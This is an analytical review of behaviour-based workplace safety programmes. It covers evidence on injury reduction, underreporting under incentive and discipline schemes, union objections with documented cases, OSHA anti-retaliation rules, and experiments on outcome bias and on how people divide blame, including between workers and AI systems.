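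Earlier reviews favour the method but share some of these problems. *Behavior-based safety 2022* summarises several. In 1993, Guastello concluded that behavioural programmes are often as effective as engineering controls. In 2009, Cooper found statistically significant reductions in injuries, using published studies and data from his own consultancy's clients. In 2012, Lebbon and colleagues found somewhat fewer injuries where there were more observations, but no significant reduction in cases that kept workers off the job.

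Advocates of the method attribute failures to poor implementation, which makes the evidence harder to weigh. In 2007 Agraz-Boeneker and colleagues described a workplace of about 200 people where every employee had to make one observation a day, using a three-page checklist. Safety did not improve. The DEKRA researchers point out that compulsory observation at that rate produces inaccurate observation cards, that the checklist covered matters unrelated to the job, and that nobody tried to change the work itself. These explanations are plausible, and the researchers say, citing a personal communication, that results improved after the employer dealt with the problems. Krause likewise says that firms which adopt the method because it is fashionable run it badly and then report that it doesn't work. But if a programme counts as genuine only when it succeeds, failures never lower the average result,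 and an employer deciding whether to buy one needs to know how often programmes go wrong.

### Injuries that nobody records

The large studies rely on recorded injuries, so a programme that discourages workers from reporting can look like one that prevents injuries. Suppose that at each of two plants, 50 workers are hurt in a year and 40 report it. The next year, a programme at the first plant reduces injuries to 30, the same proportion of workers report them, and the plant records 24. The programme at the second plant prevents no injuries, but fewer workers report them, so 50 are hurt and only 24 are recorded. Both plants record a fall of 40 per cent, but the second is worse off than before because its managers know less about its hazards.

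Comparing injuries by severity can partly test for concealment, because a worker can hide a sprained wrist but not an amputation. If concealment explains a fall in reported injuries, minor injuries should drop much more than serious ones. Manuele reports that from 1999 to 2003, American compensation claims worth more than $50,000 fell about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000. He uses this as evidence against Heinrich's second ratio. The pattern fits concealment, but it could equally mean that employers found small hazards easier to remove. The result from Lebbon and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Cases that keep workers off the job are also rarer, so a real change in them is harder to detect.

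Rewards and penalties give workers a reason not to report injuries and incidents. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes two kinds of incentive programme. Rate-based programmes reward workers for a low number of reported injuries, for instance with $100 for a year without any. The Texas City refinery tied bonuses to low injury rates. Behaviour-based programmes, in GAO's sense, reward conduct such as suggesting an improvement. GAO estimated that in 2010, 22 per cent of American manufacturers had rate-based programmes and 14 per cent had behaviour-based ones. Penalties were far more common, with almost 70 per cent disciplining workers for unsafe behaviour and 56 per cent testing workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

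Clients can add to the pressure. Among manufacturers that did contract work, about 38 per cent of those whose potential customers had asked for their injury rates ran rate-based programmes, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. A plant manager whose potential customers ask for injury rates has a commercial reason to want a low rate, whether or not he wants workers to hide injuries.

GAO's staff interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom said that rate-based rewards may discourage reporting, especially when a whole team loses its reward because one member is hurt. Fox, Hopkins and Anger describe such a scheme at two dangerous open-pit mines in *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance*. Miners earned trading stamps for working without lost-time injuries, and lost them if they or others in their group were injured. The designers had evidently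 considered concealment, because miners also lost stamps for failing to report an accident. But that penalty works only if someone discovers the unreported accident, and everyone in the group stood to lose stamps if an injury was reported.

GAO found six American studies of incentive programmes in journals from 2001 to 2011, and only two tested whether incentives suppress injury reports. One surveyed nurses in two states about rate-based rewards, the other dealt with behaviour-based rewards, and neither found an effect. Both relied on what workers remembered or believed about reporting, which may differ from what they did. A 2002 study by Hinze found fewer injuries under behaviour-based rewards and no effect from rate-based ones. If workers had been hiding many injuries to protect their rewards, the recorded rate should have fallen under the rate-based programmes too.

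The clearest evidence concerns drug testing. Morantz and Mas studied a large retail chain that tested employees after accidents, and in 2008 they reported signs that the tests discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. GAO found no studies of whether disciplining workers for unsafe acts affects reporting, though such discipline was the most common policy in its survey. Several experts thought it would, especially when an employer imposes the penalty after someone reports an injury. The question is hard to settle because researchers would need workers' medical records to find unreported injuries.

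GAO counted four studies of whether a positive safety culture affects injury reporting, and three found that it made workers more likely to report. A workplace with such a culture might therefore record more injuries than one with the same hazards where workers are afraid to report. An executive who rewarded the manager with the lower injury rate would then be rewarding underreporting.

### The advocates' reply

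Many unions oppose these programmes because they say the programmes encourage "blaming the victim", as *Unions and Behavior-Based Safety* (1999) records. *The Original Hearts and Minds Campaign and the Dereliction of Behavior-Based Safety*, a column in the oil industry magazine JPT, goes further and describes how a programme aimed at workers conveniently spares the manager and the board. Advocates answer that these criticisms describe bad programmes. Geller (2001), in *Behavior-based safety in industry*, says that the method, unlike "command-and-control" safety, gives employees tools to take control of their own safety. Krause complains that some employers use the name for supervisors' audits that focus on discipline and involve no workers. He also concedes that when workers took control of programmes, many companies left managers out, and long-term results suffered.

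Krause's main evidence comes from observers who ask why people take risks. He calls a behaviour enabled if the worker can choose the safe way, such as holding a handrail on the stairs. The same behaviour is non-enabled if there is no handrail. A behaviour is difficult if the safe way takes extra effort, such as going to find a ladder. Observers at several sites recorded the barriers behind 13,264 at-risk behaviours. The two largest categories, facilities and equipment and hazard recognition, together made up the majority. Krause concludes that most barriers lie in hardware and management systems and few in personal choice.

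If he is right, a plant's percentage-safe score largely measures what its managers have provided, even though observers compile it by watching workers. But his conclusion depends partly on how one classifies hazard recognition. A worker who missed a hazard may have been poorly trained, which is the managers' responsibility, or may have been inattentive. The observers also got the reasons from workers they had just seen taking a risk, who would rather mention a missing ladder than their own haste. Heinrich's supervisors had the opposite bias. A sceptic can discount both accounts, but the workers at least knew why they had taken the risk.

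The DEKRA programme lets observers record why someone is working unsafely. If someone is working at height without protection, the observer can choose a standard comment, such as that no safety harness was available or that there was nowhere to attach one. The steering committee can then buy harnesses or install anchor points. According to the DEKRA researchers, leaders often remark that employees use these records to show them where the hazards are, when otherwise they might only have complained. This partly answers the complaint about power, because 60 cards about one valve are harder to ignore than a fitter's unrecorded concern, but the fitter still needs someone with a budget to act on them.

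Behaviour-based safety can also target managers' behaviour. *Managerial Support and Feedback Consequences on Behavioral Safety Maintenance* (Cooper, 2006) describes work by Dov Zohar, who reported in 2000 that changing how supervisors dealt with their staff led more workers to wear hearing protection and significantly reduced minor injuries. He and Luria later obtained similar results at an oil refinery and two food factories. Zohar's changes did not extend to the directors who set the supervisors' budgets.

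### What the injury figures cannot settle

Together, the studies make it likely that well-run programmes reduce recorded injuries, and Komaki's experiment shows that feedback can change what workers do. The studies do not establish how much of the fall in recorded injuries reflects fewer actual injuries, and they contain little about deaths or major accidents, the subject of the Texas City inquiries.

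The results from the 88 DEKRA sites provide little evidence about blame because they cover only injuries, observations and survey scores. They do not include how many committees responded to a poor score by repairing equipment and how many by holding a safety talk, or whether managers disciplined workers after an injury for acts that observers had been recording for months. Average survey scores rose from 3.53 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, on questions that covered relations between employees and their leaders. This is some evidence against the fear that observation damages those relations. But the sites had also trained their leaders and shown them the earlier survey results, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the improvement.

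A programme can prevent injuries and still lead managers to blame the injured. At the bakery, feedback might persuade most of the night shift to switch off the rollers before reaching in, so fewer people would be hurt even though the guard was still missing. If someone did reach in while the rollers were running, the plant manager would have a card showing that she knew the rule, which might make it easier for him to dismiss her.

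The DEKRA researchers class behaviour-based safety as an administrative control, in the same tier of the hierarchy of controls as training. They mention internal studies in which injuries fell more at sites that used their observations to find and fix problems than at sites that did not, though they say this needs more evidence. If the finding is right, some of the benefit that consultants attribute to changing workers' behaviour comes from changing their workplaces. A company with many sites could test this by running observation and feedback at all of them and giving half of them, chosen at random, a budget to remove the hazards that observers report.

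## Trade union objections and reports from workplaces

Trade unionists were attacking behaviour-based safety by the late 1990s. Many of their complaints concern things that injury figures don't record, such as who gets a warning letter after an accident. In October 1999 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, resolved to oppose employers who "shift responsibility for worker safety" by focusing on behaviour instead of hazards and mismanagement. The resolution appears in the United Steelworkers' training manual for union members, *Behavior-Based Safety/‘Blame-the-Worker’ Safety Programs* (2010).

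Unionists define the programmes more broadly than consultants do. Their definition covers observation and feedback, but also prizes for months without injuries, discipline for workers who report injuries, and automatic drug tests after an accident. Krause also disliked prizes, so evidence against prize draws is not always evidence against his kind of programme.

### Who made the case

Much of the union case comes from Nancy Lessin, who coordinated health and safety for the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts and later worked for the United Steelworkers' training centre. Hazards (2002), a British magazine for union safety representatives, printed her advice after the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a report promoting wider use of behavioural methods. In 2003 she addressed about 1,000 safety representatives in the Australian state of Victoria, where the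 unions still publish her briefing as OHS Reps' *Behaviour Based Safety*. Australia's national union federation held a seminar on the subject, "Oh Behave!", in May 2005, according to the Maritime Union of Australia's *Behaviour Based Safety Programs*.

Lessin attributes the spread of the programmes to changes in how companies organised work. In her account, employers cut staff, combined jobs and lengthened shifts, injuries rose, and managers then decided to hide the injuries instead of reconsidering the changes. She gives no figures for this sequence, and her account is hard to test against the official record because she would attribute much of any fall in recorded injuries to workers not reporting them.

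Other unions made similar objections, sometimes in nearly the same words. *Hazards of Behavior-Based Safety*, published by the Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers and warehouse workers, credits the United Food and Commercial Workers and the Transport Workers Union at the end. One of its sentences, about members who have "worked hard to establish strong safety and health initiatives", also appears in a passage by the food workers' union that Hazards had quoted in 2002. Railroad Workers United, a group of American rail workers from several unions, lists the United Auto Workers among the opponents of behavior-based safety. This agreement shows that opposition was widespread among union leaders, but the leaflets borrow from each other, so they are not independent reports of what happens in workplaces.

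Workers Uniting, an alliance that the United Steelworkers and Unite, the largest union in Britain and Ireland, had formed in 2008, released a statement against behavioural safety at its first convention, in London in November 2011. The trade magazine ISHN reported it in *Global union rejects "behavioral safety"* (2011). The signatories, Len McCluskey of Unite and Leo Gerard of the Steelworkers, opposed any scheme that "blames the worker" and named management as the primary cause of injuries and illnesses at work. They also argued that many pure behavioural programmes break British and European law, which requires employers to remove or reduce hazards before they rely on training and protective equipment.

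### Hazards left in place

Lessin argues that every injury at work, without exception, requires a hazard, so nobody can behave unsafely unless a hazard is already there. In her view, the programmes teach people to work around the hazard. "Staying out of the line of fire" replaces a machine guard, "proper body position" replaces a redesigned workstation, and ear protectors replace a quieter machine. The Steelworkers' manual parodies this approach in three steps: identification, evaluation and "Duck!"

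Her strongest example is Brent Churchill, a 30-year-old lineman for a power company in Maine, who died after he reached for a 7,200-volt cable without his insulating gloves. He had been trained and the gloves were available, and his employer said it was his fault. But the company had cut its line crews and made overtime compulsory, and Churchill had been working through an ice storm and had slept for five of the previous sixty hours.

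Lessin's other main example, an industrial laundry in Massachusetts, resembles the invented bakery. Signs in three languages told workers to keep their hands out of jammed machines and call maintenance. Maintenance took twenty minutes to two hours to arrive, the lost output counted against the worker's daily quota, and anyone who missed the quota could lose her job. Lessin does not name the laundry.

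The rule about hazards is less informative than it sounds, because the Steelworkers count inadequate staffing, excessive hours and production pressure as hazards, along with pinch points and radiation. With a list that long, almost every accident involves a hazard by definition, but the hazard was not necessarily the easiest thing to change. *‘Blame-the-Worker’ Allegations Reveal Deep Divide Between Labor, Management* (Lee, 2014) quotes Arthur Sapper, a lawyer for employers, as saying that screwdrivers will always slip and jab people.

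The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, makes a milder version of the same argument in *Behavioural Safety* (2010), a briefing for workplace representatives. When a worker slips on a dirty abattoir floor, the employer may say that she wasn't looking, a safety professional that she had the wrong shoes, and a union representative that nobody had cleaned the floor. The TUC also doubts that observers see how people normally work, because someone who wears goggles while being watched may take them off when alone.

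### Discipline for the injured

The Steelworkers' best-documented dispute over discipline was at Hollingsworth & Vose, a specialty paper maker in West Groton, Massachusetts. The company warned 17 workers that they could lose their jobs if they were hurt again. One was Mike Piper, president of the union local, who had reported several minor injuries over six years, including a shock from a roll with a cracked cover. Another, Michele Kardon, had stepped into an uncovered hole in the floor. An electrician had slipped on ice in the company car park after a night call-out, and managers told him to walk more carefully or find a better parking space.

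About half of the 17 complained to OSHA, and the company then withdrew the warnings and ended the policy. The union's magazine reported the case in 2008 and gave names, but did not include the company's version. According to Piper, about a year before managers issued the warnings, they had rejected a union proposal to find and fix hazards.

Some employers have punished workers for injuries under fixed rules. Lessin describes a scheme that gives a worker one point for an injury that needs only medical care and five for one that causes lost time, and dismisses anyone who reaches 30. A worker would be dismissed after six lost-time accidents, whatever their cause. She also gave Lee a manufacturer's written policy, the Accident Repeater Program, under which a worker could be dismissed after five accidents in a year.

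She also gave Lee a 2010 notice to a press operator in New York State who had suffered four recordable injuries in 2.7 years. The employer suspended him for three days, barred him from the press and threatened to dismiss him after the next injury. It told him that his rate was 2,600 per cent higher than that of colleagues who had had no accidents, a meaningless figure because their rate was zero.

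Other accounts are harder to check. In These Times' *From Sudbury to Chicago, Complaints About 'Blame the Worker' Safety* reports that Jamie West, a miner from Sudbury, Ontario, told a conference that after a man broke his leg on a broken stair, the company disciplined him for not seeing it. A 2008 congressional staff report, reprinted in the Steelworkers' manual, mentions "bloody pocket syndrome", in which workers hide an injury until the end of a shift to avoid discipline.

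OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, guidance on a rule it made in 2016, describes a hypothetical employer who disciplines a worker for failing to "maintain situational awareness" after a bee stings him. The employer enforces that instruction only against workers who have been hurt, and OSHA calls the discipline a pretext. This is the best-known official version of the bee sting case, and it shows what officials thought an employer might do rather than a real punishment.

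### Prizes, vests and workers who watch each other

Unions complain about safety bingo more than any other workplace safety game. *Blame the Worker or Fix the Safety Hazard?*, by the American union United Electrical Workers (UE), describes a version in which managers draw a number every day without an accident, and workers mark their cards in the hope of winning money or a television. If someone has an accident, everybody starts again. A worker with a sprained wrist then has to choose between hiding the injury and annoying a colleague who needs one more number. The union argues that because the other players put pressure on injured workers to keep quiet, the boss no longer has to.

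In Missouri, managers at a food warehouse with 150 workers gave prizes such as $50 gift certificates in every month when nobody reported an injury. From 2009, anyone who reported an injury also had to wear a fluorescent orange vest for a week, which showed co-workers who had lost them their prizes. Lessin described the scheme in Labor Notes' *Confronting Blame-the-Worker Safety Programs* (2010). Members of Steelworkers Local 11-500 voted to buy everyone an orange vest with a sticker saying "Fix the Hazards—Don't Blame the Victim", and the employer dropped its policy before they wore them. OSHA later listed making a worker wear such a vest for a week as an example of prohibited retaliation.

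A prize draw that excluded injured workers at Alcoa's aluminium plant in Bettendorf, Iowa, is better documented. Jeff Hartford, an officer of Steelworkers Local 105, learned at a union summer school that such exclusions might be illegal. He used labour law to ask the company for the names it had removed, and the local took its evidence to the state regulator. On 31 July 2008 the regulator wrote to Alcoa that the company appeared to be discriminating against injured workers, and that this discouraged everyone from reporting injuries. It offered to close the file if Alcoa gave a written assurance that the practice would stop. Alcoa replied that it had no plans to continue it. Lessin later wrote that OSHA "made Alcoa cease and desist", which overstates what the regulator did.

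Lessin thinks observation programmes, in which workers record each other's acts, harm workers even when nobody is disciplined, because those observed feel watched and the observers gain special status. She says an observer trained to look for unsafe acts will write that a colleague is lifting badly when the job needs redesigning. This conflicts with the DEKRA researchers' account, in which observers record missing harnesses. The difference may depend on how an employer designs the observation card and whether anyone acts on it.

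| Case | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw at Alcoa, Iowa | The state regulator's letter of July 2008 | Whether anyone hid an injury because of the draw |
| Warnings at Hollingsworth & Vose | Named workers, in a union magazine | The company's reasons |
| Notice to a New York press operator | The employer's own document | How the four injuries happened |
| Orange vests in Missouri | Lessin's article, which names the union local | The employer's name and its account |
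| Man disciplined over a broken stair | A named miner's talk | The injured man's name and the company's account |
| $10,000 draw at an annual banquet for uninjured workers | An unnamed Midwestern firm in the Steelworkers' manual | Nearly everything |
| Bee sting | A hypothetical case in OSHA's guidance | Whether it ever happened |

In Lessin's most serious story, she says a machine without a guard crushed a worker to death in Massachusetts. She says colleagues had stopped reporting minor injuries on the machine because of a bingo game and a policy of drug tests after every injury. If she is right, the schemes helped cause the death. But she doesn't name the worker or the employer, or explain how she learned of the unreported injuries.

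### Safety committees

Many unionised workplaces have a joint safety committee, whose worker and management representatives inspect the site and discuss hazards. Workers Uniting complained that behavioural programmes reduce the role of these committees, and the AFL-CIO complained that employers often introduce the programmes without consulting anyone. A consultant's steering committee may look similar, but the TUC says that its recommendations go to senior managers for approval and that management may appoint its worker members. The TUC tells British representatives that they keep their legal right to a safety committee even if they join the steering committee.

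Lessin writes that union members who coordinate a programme get an office, time off their ordinary jobs and trips to conferences, and come to value these benefits. Managers sometimes repair things at the programme's request that they had refused to repair for the union. The Steelworkers' manual lists these repairs among the reasons the programmes appeal to workers. The union acknowledges that a programme can get hazards fixed, but objects that the programme's committee gets the credit.

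Unions can also weaken joint committees by leaving them. Railroad Workers United says many union locals have left in protest because managers continued to spy on, discipline and dismiss workers while the committees met. The Canadian union Unifor, by contrast, objects to behavioural programmes and wants more done through the joint committee.

### What unions propose instead

Under Lessin's simplest proposal, observers would still fill in observation cards but record only hazards, such as "guard missing on Machine #3" or too few staff in an emergency department, and never a colleague's conduct. At the bakery, the card would show the missing guard every night, and the plant manager could no longer read it as a report on the woman who reached in. The card would leave out problems that come from conduct alone, such as a worker wedging a guard open for a bet, though the observer could still record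 the open guard.

Unions also want to change what employers reward. Lessin suggests prizes for workers who identify serious hazards or propose ways to remove them. The United Electrical Workers union says it could support such schemes, but that very few exist. Unions can also respond to employers' safety displays. If a company displays the number of days since the last injury, a union can post the number of days since it asked for a repair. If the company puts up a mirror with a message saying that you are looking at the person most responsible for your safety, members can put a photograph of the chief executive under the message.

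Lessin recommends that investigators ask "why?" five times. In her example, a worker gets something in her eye because she wasn't wearing safety glasses. She wasn't wearing them because they were scratched, and they were scratched because the employer had bought cheap ones to save money. The final answer is that the employer cares more about profit than safety. The early steps are useful because they lead to better glasses instead of a reprimand. But the evidence about the glasses hardly supports the last step, which is a judgement about the employer's values. An investigator who expects to blame profit will probably do so, just as Heinrich's supervisors blamed the careless worker.

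Some unions have built fuller safety programmes. United Steelworkers documents describe Unite's Looking for Trouble and the Triangle of Prevention, a programme for investigating injuries and near misses that dates from 1997. The Steelworkers have also drafted contract language that would bar employers from disciplining injured workers who had not acted with malice or reckless intent. Because American labour law requires employers to bargain over safety, a union can demand negotiations before an employer's safety programme starts. When one employer refused to discuss DuPont's observation programme, the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which agreed that the company had to bargain.

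### American rules on prizes and discipline

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act has long prohibited retaliation against workers who exercise their rights under the Act, and OSHA treats reporting an injury as one of those rights. But OSHA could act under this section only if the worker complained within 30 days, and many workers are afraid to complain. In a March 2012 memo, OSHA officials called reporting an injury "a core employee right" and wrote that retaliation for it was illegal discrimination. Lessin praised the memo, though it restated existing law and didn't remove the deadline.

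OSHA went further in May 2016 with a rule that added the ban on retaliation to its regulations on injury records. This allowed inspectors to cite an employer even when no worker had filed a complaint before the deadline. Employers' groups objected, but on 28 November a federal court in Texas refused to block the provisions (Deffebach, 2016, *OSHA Issues Guidance on Controversial Rule Regarding Drug-Testing and Safety Incentive Policies*), and they took effect on 1 December.

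In its guidance, OSHA drew the line by how an employer treats people who haven't been hurt:

- An employer who disciplines everyone caught bypassing a saw's guard may also discipline a worker who loses two days' work after doing so.
- An employer who cancels a large cash draw solely because someone reported an injury probably breaks the rule.
- An employer who cancels the draw because a worker wore no fall protection is within the rule only if he also cancels it when he catches uninjured workers without it.

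OSHA also objected to drug tests where drugs could not have contributed to the injury, such as when a worker had a repetitive strain injury or was hurt as a bystander. It encouraged employers to reward workers for reporting hazards and near misses, completing training and joining inspections, which is close to what Lessin had asked for.

In a memo to OSHA's regional administrators on 11 October 2018, *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018), the Trump administration adopted a more permissive interpretation of the rule without changing its text. According to the wording quoted by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, a drug test after an incident would break the rule only if the employer meant to penalise the worker for reporting rather than to promote safety. ISHN's *OSHA weakens workers protections against retaliation for reporting injuries*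 argued that the memo made the rule harder for inspectors to enforce, both for drug tests and for prizes tied to injury rates. In 2019 the administration proposed writing its interpretation into a standard, according to Haynes Boone's *Matthew Deffebach in Business Insurance* (2019).

The 2016 wording and the 2018 reading are still in force. In late 2025, OSHA's index listed the memo as its only interpretation of the provision, and J. J. Keller's *Recording and reporting occupational injuries and illnesses*, a guide for employers, applies the same reading in 2026. An American employer may therefore hold a prize draw but may not use it to punish someone for reporting an injury.

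A court could still change the law. In July 2026 a federal appeals court struck down OSHA's requirement that employers record mental illnesses caused by work, because Congress had not authorised it. The ruling does not affect the ban on retaliation, but National Law Review's *5th Circuit May Have Opened Door to New Challenges* suggests that employers may use the court's reasoning to challenge OSHA's deadlines for reporting deaths and serious injuries. The older ban on retaliation, in section 11(c), is part of the statute itself, so a challenge to OSHA's power to make rules would not remove it.

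### Programmes that unions accept, and the unions' own interest

The TUC accepts that behavioural programmes can reduce injury rates, but thinks the same effort would achieve more if employers spent it on removing risks. It says that most British schemes sold as behavioural programmes are ordinary training and consultation, which representatives often welcome. Like the Baker Panel's report, the TUC's briefing uses the word "culture" to make a demand of managers, asking for a strong safety culture that is led from the top and free of blame.

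Not all workers share the unions' view. *Behaviour-Based Safety*, from Ontario's Workers Health and Safety Centre, cites a survey the centre commissioned in which 36 per cent of the province's workers believed that injuries came from colleagues' unsafe actions rather than a hazardous environment. The centre calls this view outdated. Some of those workers may have absorbed their employers' message, but others may have been describing what they had seen.

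Labour and management have also run programmes together. The case study *Unions and Behavior-Based Safety*, by researchers from West Virginia University, examined whether such a programme could succeed in a unionised workplace where both sides had begun it as "a sincere effort" to deal with problems they had identified. Neither this study nor Krause's comparison of union and non-union sites answers the unions' objection to programmes that an employer imposes alone, since joint control may be what allows a programme to succeed.

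An employer could argue that unions dislike these programmes because they lose influence to them, and union documents offer some support for this. The Steelworkers' manual calls behaviour-based safety "a long-term union-busting strategy", and Lessin writes that anything which damages solidarity weakens a union's power. This interest does not make the unions' argument about safety wrong. A union official can demand an expensive machine guard with less fear of dismissal than a volunteer observer can, an example of Silbey's countervailing power. Hazards claims that unions greatly reduce accident rates, but this too is the movement's own account. The unions' interest is a reason to scrutinise their complaint about committees more closely than the warning letters, which employers wrote.

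### What the testimony can establish

Henry Chajet, a lawyer for employers, told Lee that the unions' allegations were "hogwash" and that nobody could draw broad conclusions from anecdotes. Emily Spieler, a law professor who chaired OSHA's advisory committee on whistleblowers, replied that a single case of retaliation is unlawful and that no population data are needed to establish it. Both points are right, because one letter establishes that an employer threatened a worker for being injured, but not that the practice was spreading, which was Lessin's claim. Lance Compa, a labour relations lecturer at Cornell, thought the practice was widespread but impossible to prove, because employers would always say they were only enforcing their rules.

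Union campaigners publish the cases that support them, especially those the union won. Their collections also miss workers who kept quiet, as some at Hollingsworth & Vose apparently did for fear of retaliation. Only a sample drawn independently of both unions and employers could show whether these collections omit more unfavourable cases or more unreported ones.

Sapper raised the strongest objection to the testimony. He said that supervisors often learn of a breach only because the person who broke the rule got hurt, and that colleagues remember discipline after an injury better than discipline after an uneventful breach. An employer who punished breaches fairly could therefore still appear to be punishing injuries. His argument applies to many of the individual reprimands in union leaflets, but not to points schemes, which count the injuries themselves.

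To tell whether a company disciplined a worker for breaking a rule or for reporting an injury, someone has to compare two workers who broke the same rule, only one of whom was hurt. A US Labor Department judge made that comparison in June 2013, in a case against the Grand Trunk Western Railroad. The company had disciplined a worker who reported an injury, but not the uninjured colleague involved in the same alleged violations. The judge ordered the railroad to pay the injured man lost wages and damages.

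## Experiments and surveys on who gets blamed

Company records rarely allow a comparison as close as the one the judge had in the Grand Trunk Western case, but experimenters can create one. They write two descriptions of the same event that differ in one detail, show each to a different group of people, and compare whom the groups blame.

### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short accounts of medical decisions. In one account, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read this account twice, in different parts of the questionnaire, once with a successful operation and once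 with an operation that killed the man.

The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) and were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking behind it. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the odds were the same. Across all seven pairs, the average gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. It may have been stronger than they measured, because many students remembered their first rating and repeated it.

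Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation part with 692 people recruited online, and registered their plan in advance. Each person read only one ending. The average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 times the typical spread of individual answers, a measure called Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. When the patient had made the decision himself, d was 0.77. Everyone had to answer a question about the 8 per cent risk correctly before continuing, so ignorance of the odds can't explain the gap. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment.

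Few participants thought it was wrong to consider the outcome when judging a decision. Asked whether one should, they averaged more than 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones.

The majority were partly right. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence when the judge knows less than the person who decided, and they supplied all the odds to rule this out. An accident investigator seldom knows exactly what an operator knew, so she may reasonably give the outcome some weight. But she sees a lopsided sample because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well. At the bakery with the unguarded rollers, reaching in saved six minutes on many nights, but the investigator arrives only after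 the night it crushed a hand.

Outcome bias affects judgments of managers as well as workers. The plant manager's refusal to buy the guard also looks worse after the injury than it did when he was choosing between a guard and an oven. But readers can only judge the decisions described to them. If the accident report covers the woman's act and leaves out the manager's refusal, the bias affects only how they judge her.

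Studies of "responsibility" are harder to interpret. Aiyer and colleagues expected people to hold a decision-maker more responsible after a failure than after a success, but found the opposite, with average ratings of 5.51 out of 7 after a failure and 6.01 after a success. In 1966, by contrast, Elaine Walster had found that people judged a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Participants may take the word to include credit as well as blame. Baron and Hershey add that it may refer to how much punishment someone deserves rather than whether they decided badly.

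Accident investigators also judge conduct from the outside. Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett argued in 1971 that people tend to explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by character. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 601 people divided responsibility for discriminatory lending between two members of a bank's team. Some imagined being on the team, while others judged an employee called Jo. Jo received 8 to 10 more points out of 100 than people gave themselves. Self-protection would produce the same gap, so the result is only weak support for Jones and Nisbett's idea. But it suggests that a manager and an injured worker will lean towards different views of who is to blame, even if they agree on every fact.

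### One accident, three reports

Considering decision-makers' intentions before judging them seems to reduce outcome bias, based on a 2016 experiment by Sezer and colleagues that Aiyer and colleagues cite. An accident report can include or omit this kind of information, and *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) tested what difference that makes.

One study used a real accident on a construction site. Two fitters were tightening bolts at the top of a tall scaffold when one of them knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. It fell 16 metres through a gap and landed about 3 metres from another crew. Nobody was hurt. The researchers sent the case to operational staff at three construction companies, including engineers, construction managers and safety advisers, and 93 took part. Each read one of three reports, chosen at random, and proposed three corrective actions.

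- The original report, with the names changed, told the story step by step. It stressed that the fitters had written on their risk assessment that they needed tool lanyards and drop mats, and then used neither. It also mentioned that they had asked for a better wrench, which was unavailable "due to commercial reasons".
- The systems report summarised the accident in a paragraph. It then analysed the strengths and weaknesses of the briefing, the personnel, the tools, the work environment and the way the crew did the task.
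- The multiple-accounts report gave the story of each person involved in his own words, contradictions included, and listed the constraints they had described.

Two coders sorted the proposals without knowing which report had prompted them. Of the proposals from readers of the original report, 27.55 per cent targeted the people involved, for example by retraining them. The figure was 8 per cent for the systems report and 5.15 per cent for the multiple accounts. Four proposals called for punishment, including "Immediate dismissal of mechanical crew", all from readers of the original report.

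This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether the way a company writes up an accident affects who has to change. However, the reports differed in content as well as style, because the two newer ones contained facts that the original author had left out. In the multiple accounts, for instance, both fitters apparently said managers would use the risk assessment form against them if something went wrong. A reader who learns this has a reason to change the form, whatever the style of the report. Heraghty and colleagues reply that the style determines which facts an author includes. That is plausible, but it means the experiment tested whole reports, not wording alone.

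The result is also less certain than it looks. The statistical test appears to treat each proposal as independent, although each reader wrote about three. The four calls for punishment could have come from only two people. If so, there is about a one in nine chance that both would have received the original report. Derek Heraghty wrote the two newer reports and worked for one of the companies. The analysis used his coding, though the other coder's agreed closely with it.

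The "system-focussed" category, which covered 86 per cent of all proposed remedies, is very broad. It includes making lanyards compulsory, with recorded training for every operative, which is only an administrative measure in the hierarchy of controls. A proposal could therefore count as fixing the system and still leave the burden with the person on the scaffold. Readers also knew that no real crew would lose their jobs over their answers and no real manager would resent them.

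### Working beside a machine

Blame is harder to divide between a person and a machine, because nobody can discipline a machine. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied crashes in cars that a driver and an automated system control together. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the driver more than the car.

Nyilasy and colleagues found something similar in office work. They ran four experiments, including the one about Jo, with 1,801 people from an online research panel. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found the team responsible for an error but did not show which member had made it. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, from 0 (the employee bore none of it) to 100 (the employee bore all of it).

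| Error | Whose responsibility | Average with a human colleague | Average with an AI system | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (302 people) | Participant's own | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances (602 people, with the next row) | An employee's | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Lending beyond clients' means (296 people) | Participant's own | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
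| Discriminatory lending (601 people, with the next row) | Jo's | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

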